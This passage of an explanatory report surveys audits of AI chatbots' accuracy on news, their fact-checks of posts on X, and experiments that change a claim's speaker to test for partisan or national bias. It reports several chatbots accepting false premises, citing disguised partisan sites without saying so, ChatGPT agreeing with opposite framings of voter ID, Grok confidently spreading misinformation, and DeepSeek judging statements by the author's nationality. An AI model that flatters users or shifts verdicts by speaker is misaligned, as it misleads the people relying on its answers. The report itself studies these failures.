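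| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | not tested | not tested |

Scores above 90% on events a few hours old are impressive, but the answer options help the chatbots. On a single day in April, the researchers ran the questions both ways, and accuracy fell from 87% with options to about 70% without them. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats.

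Without search, accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 points, to between 51% and 61%. This complicates NewsGuard's explanation for its 2025 results. Search helps when reliable reports of an event are easy to find, but it may hurt when the main sources on a rumour are the sites that invented it.

Suzgun and colleagues had three AI models sort the 1,497 errors by cause. The models attributed 39% to failing to find relevant material, 33% to using a source with different details, and only 3% to misreading the right source. All three agreed on the cause of just over half of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but search is clearly important.

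Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% for the other five services, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The figure in the BBC Hindi article was 7%, but a chatbot found a figure of 10–12% on an English-language industry site and answered 10%. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet.

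The sailor example also shows a weakness in the answer key, which counts a response as wrong if it differs from the BBC article, even if another source supports it. The BBC's Hindi service runs more local stories, which chatbots do worse on in every language. All the searches came from US servers, which may have favoured English pages. When Suzgun and colleagues compared questions on the same topic, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

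Answers in Russian, by contrast, were almost as accurate as those in English. But in a NewsGuard audit (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*), leading chatbots failed more than half the time in Russian, counting both false answers and refusals as failures. The results can both be right, because finding a detail in a BBC Russian report is a different task from rejecting a false story that many Russian sites repeat.

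The altered questions produced the lowest scores. One stated that all nine people missing after an avalanche at Lake Tahoe had died, then asked who the six survivors were. One option correctly described the nine victims, so a chatbot that matched the wording would choose it. GPT-5 accepted the false premise in 64% of such questions. Claude detected the problem in 78% but chose "Insufficient information" in only 46%, so it often picked another option despite detecting it.

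That scoring is strict, since a user who sees the correction may not be misled. The scores also don't show how often a chatbot would have called a sound question unanswerable, because the ordinary questions had no sixth option. As with the warnings in *Beyond Belief*, greater caution could improve the score without improving discernment. Each chatbot answered only 100 altered questions, but the difference between Grok's 70% and GPT-5's 19% is much too large to be due to chance.

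### Answers that change from day to day

Averages can stay steady while individual answers change. GPT-5's daily accuracy in the Stanford audit had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. With 150 questions a day and an accuracy of 85%, chance alone would produce

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 150) = 0.029.

The day-to-day variation was therefore no larger than one would expect from using different questions each day. It does not show whether GPT-5 would have given the same answer to the same question on both Tuesday and Wednesday.

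Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 of the questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions.

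Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The errors were mostly less dramatic, such as giving outdated figures or policies as current. Several chatbots also described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. In a few cases chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one stopped giving a coherent answer. Errors like these could mislead someone about a benefit or a right, but a test of viral hoaxes would not detect them.

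In Full Fact's separate tests of circulating false claims, described earlier, several chatbots still gave misinformation after Full Fact had published its correction. A correction therefore helps only if the chatbot's search finds it and the model relies on it.

A chatbot's answer can change because new material appears on the web, the company updates the chatbot, or the model picks each token by a random draw. NewsGuard adds that a user's location, subscription and earlier conversations can matter, and warns that anyone repeating its audit weeks later will probably get different results. An auditor who asks a question once a day can't tell these causes apart. Asking it ten times on each of two consecutive days would at least let the auditor estimate how much the answers vary by chance, and saving the cited pages would show whether the evidence had changed.

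### Partisan websites as sources

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several outlets reported that chatbots were citing "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites disguised as local newspapers. Much of this coverage traces back to an article that two NewsGuard analysts published in *Politico Magazine* on 25 September 2026. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the article's main results.

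The analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven chatbots questions based on the sites' recent coverage. Of the 168 answers, 48% cited at least one pink slime site. The rate was 71% for ChatGPT, 54% for Copilot and Perplexity, 50% for Claude, 42% for Gemini, 38% for Meta AI and 29% for Grok. Only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

These figures measure citations, not false statements. Most of the answers also cited other sources, and a partisan site can report a vote or a campaign promise accurately. The questions were about subjects the sites had covered, so the 48% doesn't apply to election questions in general. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, enough to show a difference between ChatGPT and Grok but not between ChatGPT and Copilot.

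Left-leaning sites appeared in 36% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 12%. The analysts suggest the left-leaning sites may appear more often because they publish much more. Ruling out a preference in the chatbots would require comparing sites with similar output and search rankings. In the PolitiFact test by DeVerna and colleagues, the cited sites also leaned towards those that Democrats share, and the test left open whether this reflected a preference.

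Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) summarises a narrower test that NPR published on 30 October. NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives, and about half the answers (19) cited a network of sites promoting Democrats. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, whose 16 stories were all about McCann. NPR could not find out who ran the sites. Because the network mostly promotes Democrats, the test can't show whether ChatGPT would treat a similar Republican network differently.

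For *Introducing NewsBench*, Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, studied political slant in 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It scored the answers with AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a bipartisan group of experts 86% of the time. Almost a quarter of the answers failed its neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times, while Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left.

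Those ratios show the direction of the failures, not how common they were, and an answer can be slanted without containing a false statement. The failures can also have different causes. When told that voter ID laws protect democracy and, separately, that they threaten it, ChatGPT agreed both times, while Grok took the right-wing position both times. ChatGPT's answers look like sycophancy and Grok's like a fixed political leaning, but both count as failures of neutrality. The check didn't test whether the chatbots would judge the same factual claim differently depending on whether it came from a Democrat or a Republican.

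### Which rankings hold

Forum AI also checked the answers for factual errors, and its ranking differs sharply from NewsGuard's. The table shows error rates, so lower is better.

| Chatbot | Repeated a false claim (NewsGuard, 2025) | Wrong on same-day news (Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) | Answer contained an error (Forum AI, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 15% | 9% |
| Claude | 10% | 10% | 41% |
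| Gemini | 17% | 4–6% | 25% |
| Grok | about 33%, averaged with You.com | 5% | 43% |

The chatbots' rankings vary from test to test. ChatGPT is the worst of the four in the first two columns and the best in the third, while Claude falls from first place to third. Grok is near the top on same-day news and last in Forum AI's test. It did best on 75 questions about the 2026 Scottish election, for which *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* reports inaccuracies in about 9% of Grok's answers and 46% of ChatGPT's. Perplexity repeated more false claims than eight of the other nine chatbots NewsGuard tested. But it came first, and ChatGPT second from last, when the British consumer organisation Which? tested chatbots on consumer advice.

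The audits disagree partly because they define errors differently. Forum AI fails an answer if any detail is wrong, such as a share price that is off by a few dollars, so longer answers have more chances to fail. NewsGuard checks only whether the answer repeats the false claim. Results also depend on the choice of questions. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that, in Forum AI's data, 26% of answers on lasting subjects contained errors, compared with 44% on breaking news. The products also changed between audits. ChatGPT ran on GPT-5 in NewsGuard's 2025 test, while Forum AI's results include answers from GPT-5.5.

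Gemini ranks most consistently, placing in the top two of the four chatbots in every column and second on Stanford's altered questions. But in another large audit, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries compared it with ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and Gemini did worst, mainly because of poor sourcing. No chatbot leads in all of these audits, and ChatGPT did poorly in most of them but not in Forum AI's.

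## Fact-checks on X and the party of the person posting

On X, users who doubt a post can reply to it, tag a chatbot and ask whether the post is true. Elon Musk's Grok and its rival Perplexity both answer in public, leaving a record of who wrote the post, who doubted it and what the verdict was. Researchers can therefore study verdicts on posts that users chose themselves, and compare the verdicts for Republicans' and Democrats' posts.

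In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to the two bots from February to September 2025. The requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events. According to Indicator, a publication about digital deception, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

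### Who asks which bot

X profiles don't state a party, so researchers have to estimate it. An earlier paper on X by the same team, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), combined three estimates. The first scored users by the politicians and other political figures they followed. The second used their social connections to place them on a scale from −2.5 (strongly liberal) to 2.5 (strongly conservative), and counted anyone above 1 as a Republican and everyone else as a Democrat. When these two disagreed or one was missing, GPT-4o mini inferred a leaning from the user's 500 latest posts. The researchers kept only users for whom at least two estimates gave the same party.

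Random errors in such estimates put some accounts in the wrong group, which makes any difference between the groups look smaller. The third estimate could make the difference look larger, because a model that associates certain rumours with Republicans may classify an account as Republican for repeating them. In the 2025 paper, Republicans had 2.3 times as many posts flagged as misleading as Democrats under the full procedure. Using only one of the first two estimates gave a ratio of 1.7 or 2.1.

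In the 2026 data, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. The two groups may doubt different posts, which could skew a comparison of all the verdicts from each bot. Renault and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the bots on posts that both had rated. Users of both parties were more likely to request checks of posts by Republicans.

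### How often the verdicts agree

Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 13.6%, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. On the remaining 33.8%, they disagreed less sharply, with at least one giving a verdict other than plain "true" or "false".

Human fact-checkers also rated a sample of 100 posts. Grok's verdicts matched theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers themselves. Versions of Grok accessed through its API agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at rates not significantly different from 64.0%. The public bot's settings or differences between the models could explain the gap.

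Agreement of 64% may seem low for professionals, but other research on difficult material has produced almost the same figure. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, asked three fact-checkers to research 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. The possible ratings were "true", "misleading", "false" and "can't tell". All three fact-checkers agreed on 49.3% of the articles, and exactly two agreed on 42.0%. When exactly two agree, one of the three possible pairs matches, so the average agreement between two fact-checkers was

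0.493 + 0.420 / 3 = 0.63.

A later version of the Renault paper, from September 2026, found a smaller gap between Grok and the fact-checkers. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that it counts 1,555,275 requests and uses 188 posts that three hired fact-checkers rated. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. When two fact-checkers disagree, no verdict can match both, so a much higher score for Grok would be hard to achieve against their ratings.

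Wack and Warren also had Perplexity's search model check a sample of Grok's verdicts from early 2026. When it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. These figures are much higher than 52.6%, probably because they leave out Grok's mixed verdicts and the posts Perplexity couldn't resolve.

Grok has also made serious errors during fast-moving news. DFRLab, a disinformation research group, studied about 130,000 posts for *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) and found Grok's verdicts inconsistent. In *Who gets Grokked the most?* (2026), Mantzarlis reports that Grok confidently spread misinformation about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran. He advises against trusting it on breaking news, but adds that research suggests its verdicts may be more right than wrong overall and may improve over time.

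### Two explanations for the partisan gap

Renault and colleagues found that both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. The bots may be biased against Republicans, or a larger share of the Republican posts in the data may really be inaccurate, a base-rate difference like the one in LIAR.

The overall rates cannot show which explanation is right. In the invented example below, a bot rates 44% of posts by Democrats and 56% of posts by Republicans as inaccurate under either explanation.

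| | Posts that are inaccurate | Inaccurate posts rated inaccurate | Accurate posts rated inaccurate | All posts rated inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, under either explanation | 40% | 80% | 20% | 44% |
| Republicans, if base rates differ | 60% | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| Republicans, if the bot is biased | 40% | 90% | 34% | 56% |

A mixture of the two explanations could also produce the same totals. Only the bot's errors within each party can separate them, and the samples that fact-checkers rated are too small to measure those errors. Suppose the 100 posts divided evenly by party and accuracy, leaving 25 accurate posts from each party. The difference of 14 percentage points in accurate posts rated inaccurate (20% against 34%) would then have a standard error of

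√(0.20 × 0.80 / 25 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 25) = 0.12,

or 12 points, so chance could easily hide it or produce it. For an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, researchers would need about 150 accurate posts from each party.

Bias could explain why Grok shows the same pattern as Perplexity, even though Musk would be unlikely to want a chatbot that is unfair to Republicans. Mantzarlis notes that Grok still relies on mainstream sources that Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters. If Perplexity uses similar sources, the two bots could share a leaning that neither company intended. They could also be responding to what Republicans tend to write about, regardless of who wrote it.

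### Users choose which posts the bots check

A base-rate difference in these data need not mean that Republicans post more inaccurate information in general, because the bots only rate posts that somebody asks about. Suppose that 20% of each party's posts are inaccurate. Users ask about 1% of the accurate posts by either party, 3% of the inaccurate Democratic posts and 6% of the inaccurate Republican ones, perhaps because the latter reach more people. The share of checked posts that are inaccurate is then

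Democrats: (0.20 × 0.03) / (0.20 × 0.03 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 43%

Republicans: (0.20 × 0.06) / (0.20 × 0.06 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 60%.

An unbiased bot would rate more of the Republican posts as inaccurate even though the parties' posts are equally accurate. Republican posts would also attract more requests, as they do in the real data. Selection could also have the opposite effect. If many users questioned accurate Republican posts because they disliked the author, the gap in verdicts would understate a real difference in the accuracy of the parties' posts.

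Wack and Warren show how much the share of "true" verdicts can depend on who chooses the claims. They collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, and concentrated on posts that were still online and were not replies. Users had chosen these posts, and Grok called 51.4% of the 19,042 that it rated true or false "true". By their calculation, professional fact-checkers rated only 8% of the claims they chose to check as true. Grok would presumably call far more posts false if fact-checkers chose them. When Wack and Warren counted every request separately, Grok's share of "true" verdicts fell to 46.9%, which suggests that posts it called false attracted more requests.

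A request doesn't always express doubt either. Some users tag Grok to mock the person who wrote the post. A language model that coded the requests for Wack and Warren classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Excluding those requests raised the share of posts that Grok judged true by only about two points. But Wack and Warren did not break their results down by party, so mockery could still affect one party's posts more than the other's.

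### Evidence from Community Notes

X's Community Notes program provides a check that doesn't depend on chatbots or professional fact-checkers. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. An algorithm gives a note "helpful" status only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it highly.

Renault and colleagues (2025) examined 218,382 notes written from January 2023 to June 2024, before Grok began answering on X. Of these notes, 60% were on posts by Republicans. A proposed note is weak evidence that a post is misleading, since people may object to the post's politics. For example, volunteers proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 were rated helpful.

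Of the notes on Republican posts, 10.4% were rated helpful, compared with 6.8% of those on Democratic posts. Republicans wrote 70% of the posts with helpful notes (13,658 against 5,911), the ratio of 2.3 mentioned above. The gap between the parties was wider for helpful notes than for proposed ones. The requirement for agreement across the political divide should have narrowed it if it had come only from Democratic volunteers targeting their opponents. The gap was largest for health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the flagged posts, and smallest for the economy, where they wrote 64%.

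Renault and colleagues also checked whether Republicans simply post more. In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Democrats had written more than Republicans, although the Republican share had grown considerably since Musk bought the company. This check didn't account for views. Posts that more people see are more likely to attract a note, so larger audiences for Republican posts could explain part of the gap. When Renault and colleagues examined which proposed notes were rated helpful, they adjusted for follower numbers, and the difference between the parties remained.

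These results support a base-rate difference on X, though its true size is uncertain. They don't rule out an additional bias in Grok or Perplexity. Researchers could use Community Notes to look for one. In the 2026 paper's comparison, the bots rated as true 21–28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. Dividing these misses by the poster's party would show whether the bots are more lenient towards one side.

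Community Notes are less useful for finding accurate posts that a bot wrongly calls inaccurate, because X never displays notes that confirm a post. Volunteers still write them, and Wack and Warren found 2,981 on the posts in their sample. Raters marked these notes "helpful" more often than notes that called a post misleading (61% of ratings versus 50%). Researchers could use the confirming notes to identify accurate posts, but without the safeguard of requiring cross-party agreement.

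Newer notes may also be a less independent check. Indicator reports that automated writers produced about 18% of helpful notes in early January 2026, up from 11% in December. It also describes research by Zhou and Hou, who found that Community Notes had fewer contributors, notes and ratings in the three months after Grok's launch than they estimated it would have had without Grok.

### Whether the fact-checkers are partisan

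Much of the evidence on chatbots' accuracy uses professional fact-checkers' ratings as ground truth, but many Americans think those fact-checkers are biased. Allen and colleagues cite a Poynter study in which 70% of Republicans and 50% of Americans overall held that view. If fact-checkers are biased against Republicans, a chatbot's agreement with them does not show that it is fair, because a chatbot with the same bias would agree with them more often than a neutral one would.

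*Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) reviews accusations that fact-checkers are politically biased. In 2011, Ostermeier reported that PolitiFact rated Republican statements false at three times the rate of Democratic ones, and asked whether selection bias was the reason. In 2022, the conservative site NewsBusters said that PolitiFact was nearly six times more likely to defend Biden than to check his facts. Others accuse fact-checkers of ignoring inconvenient truths. PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, replies that the site aims to balance its checks between the parties.

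These complaints mix several possible biases. Fact-checkers might check Republicans more often, choose weaker statements from them, or rate their statements more harshly than equally accurate ones from others. A high share of "false" ratings for Republicans does not show which of these biases exist, if any.

To test how often PolitiFact checks each party's politicians, Greene and colleagues counted its checks of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. They included the many members it never checked, whom some earlier studies had left out. They found that 20% of members received 90% of the checks. Senator Bernie Sanders received more than all the members from 22 states combined.

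Greene and colleagues then controlled for media coverage, leadership positions, time in office, social media activity and the quality of the content each member shared. Congressional leaders, a group that included recent presidential candidates, received about two more checks a year than other members. Republicans received 0.03 more checks a year than Democrats, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 fewer to 0.16 more. Since the average member received 0.38 checks a year, the study doesn't rule out a moderate difference between the parties, but it is good evidence that prominence matters far more than party.

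The number of checks also doesn't show which statements PolitiFact chose. It could check two senators equally often but pick one senator's most doubtful remarks and the other's safest ones. Greene and colleagues likewise leave open whether fact-checkers rate equally truthful statements differently depending on the speaker's party. Both possibilities matter for chatbot tests because they reuse the statements as well as the ratings.

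*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how the *Washington Post* and PolitiFact rated false and misleading statements by Donald Trump. The two organisations agreed almost completely on whether a statement was true or false, and moderately on how deceptive it was. The verdicts are therefore unlikely to reflect only one newsroom's judgment. But both newsrooms could share a political leaning, and a study of one Republican cannot show whether they would have judged a Democrat by the same standard.

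Ratings by ordinary people from both parties are a better test of whether fact-checkers share a political leaning. Allen and colleagues had 1,128 Americans rate the same 207 articles that their three fact-checkers rated. Half of the lay participants saw only each article's headline and opening, and the other half also saw its publisher. Among those who saw the publisher, the average rating of a politically balanced group of 22 people correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average rating. The average correlation between individual fact-checkers was 0.62. The comparison slightly favours the lay groups, because averaging three fact-checkers' ratings cancels some of their individual errors.

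Groups of 26 people who knew each article's publisher could also separate articles that most fact-checkers rated "true" from the others, with an AUC of 0.86 (equivalent to a d′ of about 1.5). They agreed with the fact-checkers as much on political articles as on others, although the fact-checkers agreed less with one another about politics (0.56 versus 0.69).

These results make it unlikely that fact-checkers' ratings merely express one party's opinions. But people who preferred the Democratic Party agreed with the fact-checkers more than others did, either because they judged the articles better or because they shared the fact-checkers' outlook. A correlation of 0.66 is also compatible with fact-checkers being somewhat harsher on articles that favour Republicans.

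Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* (2024) summarises a study by Mosleh, Yang and colleagues of 9,000 Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Twitter later suspended Trump supporters 4.4 times as often as Biden supporters. The Trump supporters had also shared significantly more links to untrustworthy websites, whether the sites were rated by politically balanced groups or by panels made up only of Republicans. A liberal leaning among the raters cannot explain the result from the Republican-only panels.

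Together with the evidence from Community Notes, this makes it unlikely that partisan fact-checkers fully explain the gap on X. It doesn't show that the chatbots are neutral. Randomly assigning party labels to identical claims can test that more directly.

### What verdicts do to readers

Chatbots' fact-checks on X can influence what people believe. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that chatbots' fact-checks made readers' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Knowing that a fact-check came from Grok made participants' responses depend on their party, but knowing that it came from Perplexity did not.

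*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with less encouraging results. It tested ChatGPT's fact-checks on 40 political headlines, half of them true, with equal numbers favourable to each party. Some participants saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, some could choose whether to see them, some saw human fact-checks and some saw none. ChatGPT identified most of the false headlines, but its fact-checks, unlike the human ones, did not significantly improve readers' ability to tell true headlines from false ones. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, readers believed the headline less.

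The two experiments used different bots and material, and ChatGPT has changed a great deal since the earlier one in 2023. But wrong "false" verdicts could still do harm on X. If Grok's own verdicts are roughly right, about half of the posts that people ask it to check are accurate, so it has many chances to call a true post false. If it does so more often with one party's posts, readers will become too sceptical of that party.

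Readers often have little besides Grok's answer to help them judge a post. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok typically answered within a minute, and only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Only 3.3% of the posts displayed a Community Note when the researchers checked months later, and half of those notes had appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok.

Knowing that AI was involved doesn't seem to make people ignore a fact-check. In three experiments with 3,978 people, *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) found that fact-checks still helped readers who knew AI was involved tell true from false. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) found that AI fact-checks can do more than traditional methods to discourage Republicans from sharing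 false posts by other Republicans. The partisan response to Grok may therefore have more to do with the reputation of Grok or Musk than with AI in general.

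## Experiments that change who makes the claim

Posts on X differ in both author and content, so researchers can't easily tell which one a chatbot is reacting to. Minimal pairs can separate the two by keeping the claim the same and changing only the speaker, for example from a Democrat to a Republican. If "false" verdicts then increase by more than the noise floor, the speaker's label caused the increase.

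These experiments only work if changing the speaker doesn't change the claim. "I voted against the bill" may be true of one senator and false of another, so changing the speaker can change the right answer. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore left out first-person claims and claims with a "Says..." attribution. They also gave posters a party only when the claim was politically neutral. A Republican praising Barack Obama's health law would be unusual, and a model might react to that mismatch rather than to the party.

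### When the speaker is evidence

A verdict can justifiably change with the speaker, since people reasonably trust a source less after it has been wrong several times. When AlDahoul and Zaki gave a poster a history of two false posts, six of the commercial models raised their falsity ratings by 1.3 to 7.0 points out of 100. For GPT-4o they also had token probabilities, which moved much further, enough to raise a 50% probability of "false" to about 75%. Changing the poster's job moved that probability by about one point.

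How much a speaker's record of past ratings should count depends on how the rated statements were chosen. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) warns that PolitiFact doesn't pick statements at random, so a model that learns from the tallies of past ratings in the LIAR dataset may do well there and badly elsewhere. Suppose a politician makes 1,000 statements, 50 of them false, and fact-checkers examine 20 of the false ones and 10 of the true ones. Her record is then 67% false, although only 5% of her statements are. A model that relied on the record would greatly overestimate the chance that her other statements are false.

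A speaker's party, nationality and gender are weaker evidence than their track record, because they don't show what the speaker has got right or wrong.

### Party labels on fact-checked statements

Jeoung and colleagues tested party labels on the 3,547 "true" and "false" LIAR statements described earlier. Four models judged each statement alone, with the speaker's name, with the speaker's party, and with both. The table covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which answered nearly every prompt. Each cell gives the figure for Democrats, then Republicans.

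| Prompt | Accuracy | False positives | True statements called false | Difference in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, statement alone | 63% / 66% | 13% / 16% | 44% / 48% | 0.11 |
| with name | 61% / 63% | 15% / 18% | 42% / 48% | 0.14 |
| with party | 61% / 59% | 19% / 26% | 36% / 41% | 0.10 |
| with both | 61% / 61% | 17% / 22% | 39% / 44% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4, statement alone | 63% / 71% | 6% / 6% | 54% / 62% | 0.22 |
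| with name | 68% / 72% | 15% / 15% | 30% / 34% | 0.22 |
| with party | 66% / 72% | 12% / 11% | 39% / 45% | 0.24 |
| with both | 67% / 72% | 14% / 13% | 34% / 40% | 0.26 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two and the number of false statements per party. The calculation treats the false positive rate as the share of all statements that were false but that the model called true, because this is the reading that fits the published figures. The final column shows how much more likely the model was to answer "false" for Republicans, after adjusting for the larger share of false statements in their sample.

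The labels changed GPT-4's verdicts a lot, but by about the same amount for both parties. It called more than half of the true statements false without any label, and about a third with the speaker's name. The difference in c between the parties was 0.22 without labels and between 0.22 and 0.26 with them, each with a sampling error of about 0.05. For GPT-3.5, the difference stayed between 0.10 and 0.14.

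Both models were harder on Republican statements even when the prompt didn't mention anyone's party, so the cause must lie in the statements. Republicans may have talked more about subjects where the models are more likely to reject claims, or the true Republican statements in the sample may sound less plausible. The models may also have recognised famous quotations or guessed the party from the text, so leaving out the label doesn't necessarily hide the speaker's party.

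The models also did not use party as a statistical clue. In this sample, the odds that a statement is false are about twice as high for Republicans. To get as many answers right as possible, a judge with GPT-4's discernment (a d′ of about 1) would need c to differ between the parties by about ln(2.05) / 1 = 0.7. Showing GPT-4 the party widened its difference in c by 0.02.

Gemini Pro's result was less clear. The party label alone left its difference in c at 0.29, but the speaker's name raised it to about 0.46. When it saw the name, it called 17% of the true Democratic statements and 28% of the true Republican ones false. A name also carries the speaker's own reputation, so this isn't clearly a reaction to party. The model also left 3–6% of the prompts unanswered.

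Llama 2 70B gave a verdict on 73% of the statements when they appeared alone, but on only 4% when the prompt included the party. Jeoung and colleagues point out that with the label, its accuracy on Democratic statements rose from 48% to 74%, while its accuracy on Republican ones fell. This is poor evidence of partisanship, because the 74% is 17 correct answers out of 23, and those 23 are only the statements the model didn't refuse to judge.

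A more basic limit is that every statement in the experiment kept its real speaker, so Jeoung and colleagues never showed a model a Republican's statement under a Democratic label. AlDahoul and Zaki mention a 2026 code repository by Lamasheva that swaps the party labels on LIAR claims. They cite it as showing that party can shift judgements of identical content, but they don't give the size or direction of the shift. The four models Jeoung and colleagues used are also several generations old.

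### Party names and what a statement means

A party label can also change what a model takes a statement to mean. In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) repeated with language models an experiment that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had run on ten human coders in 2018. The task was to judge whether each of 200 sentences about immigration, taken from Austrian election manifestos, was positive, negative or neutral towards it, which is a question of interpretation rather than truth.

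Each sentence appeared in five versions. One had no party name ("We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy"), and the others named the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party after "We". Two ChatGPT models and two Llama models labelled all 1,000 versions ten times at a temperature of zero.

The Greens' name made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to call a sentence positive. The Freedom Party's name made them 17.2 points more likely to call it negative. The names of the two centrist parties had smaller effects in the expected directions, whereas the human coders had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party. These shifts are much larger than the random variation between runs, since the models mostly gave the same labels each time and the Llama models almost always did.

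Some of this is a sensible use of the party name to interpret a sentence. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example of a politician saying "we should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which probably means helping them if the speaker is a Green but not if the speaker is from the Freedom Party. But the models also applied the party name more rigidly than people did. Among sentences that GPT-4o had rated neutral without a party name, adding the Social Democrats' name changed 18% to positive and none to negative. The human coders changed similar shares to positive and to negative. When a sentence already seemed negative and carried the Freedom Party's name, the models rated it negative almost every time, compared with 80% of the time for the human coders.

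Vallejo Vera and Driggers then repeated the test with 200 sentences from parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive subjects, and found no systematic difference between the parties. A party's name seems to matter when the model strongly associates the party with a particular view on the subject.

Fact-checking involves interpretation too. Before judging whether "the border is secure", a model has to interpret "secure", and a party label might influence that interpretation. The Austrian results make such an effect plausible for vague political claims. They don't show how often it would change a verdict, and they come from German texts about one country's politics.

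### Nationality and agreement

Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich varied the speaker's nationality in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (*Science Advances*, November 2025). They had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral each write 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as vaccine mandates, climate policy and Taiwan's sovereignty, for a total of 4,800. All four models then rated every statement under ten conditions, for 192,000 ratings. The prompt named no source in one condition and in the others credited the text to an AI model, to "a person", or to a person from China, France or the United States.

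The ratings measured agreement, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The statements came from a prompt for "the right position to hold" on a topic, so most are opinions, and there is no answer key. A lower rating therefore doesn't mean that a model was less accurate, or even that it would have labeled the statement false.

When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rating model and writing model. In UZH's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, Spitale concludes that there is no "war of ideologies" between models. That goes somewhat further than the test allows, because models asked for the right position tend to write moderate paragraphs that most other models can accept. Hard-line statements from both sides might have divided them more. Even in this set, DeepSeek's agreement with Grok's statements on Taiwan averaged only 56%.

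Agreement fell when the prompt said that the author was "a person from China". For the three topics in international relations (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), the table shows how much agreement changed from the condition without a source, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 |

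Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek's agreement dropped by 6.2 points, also the largest drop of the four. The three topics in the table make up an eighth of the statements but account for about half of that drop. The average drop on the other 21 topics works out to 3.6 points. DeepSeek also showed a strong effect on statements about media freedom, but no visible effect on those about the environment.

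DeepSeek was hardest on Chinese speakers even though a Chinese company developed it, and the explanations it gave with its ratings suggest why. It rated a statement in favour of Taiwanese sovereignty at 85% when the author was "a person" but at 0% when the author was from China, explaining that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. A statement condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine likewise fell from 95% to 15% because it differed from China's official neutrality. DeepSeek appears to have rated how well each statement fit its author instead of its own agreement with the statement.

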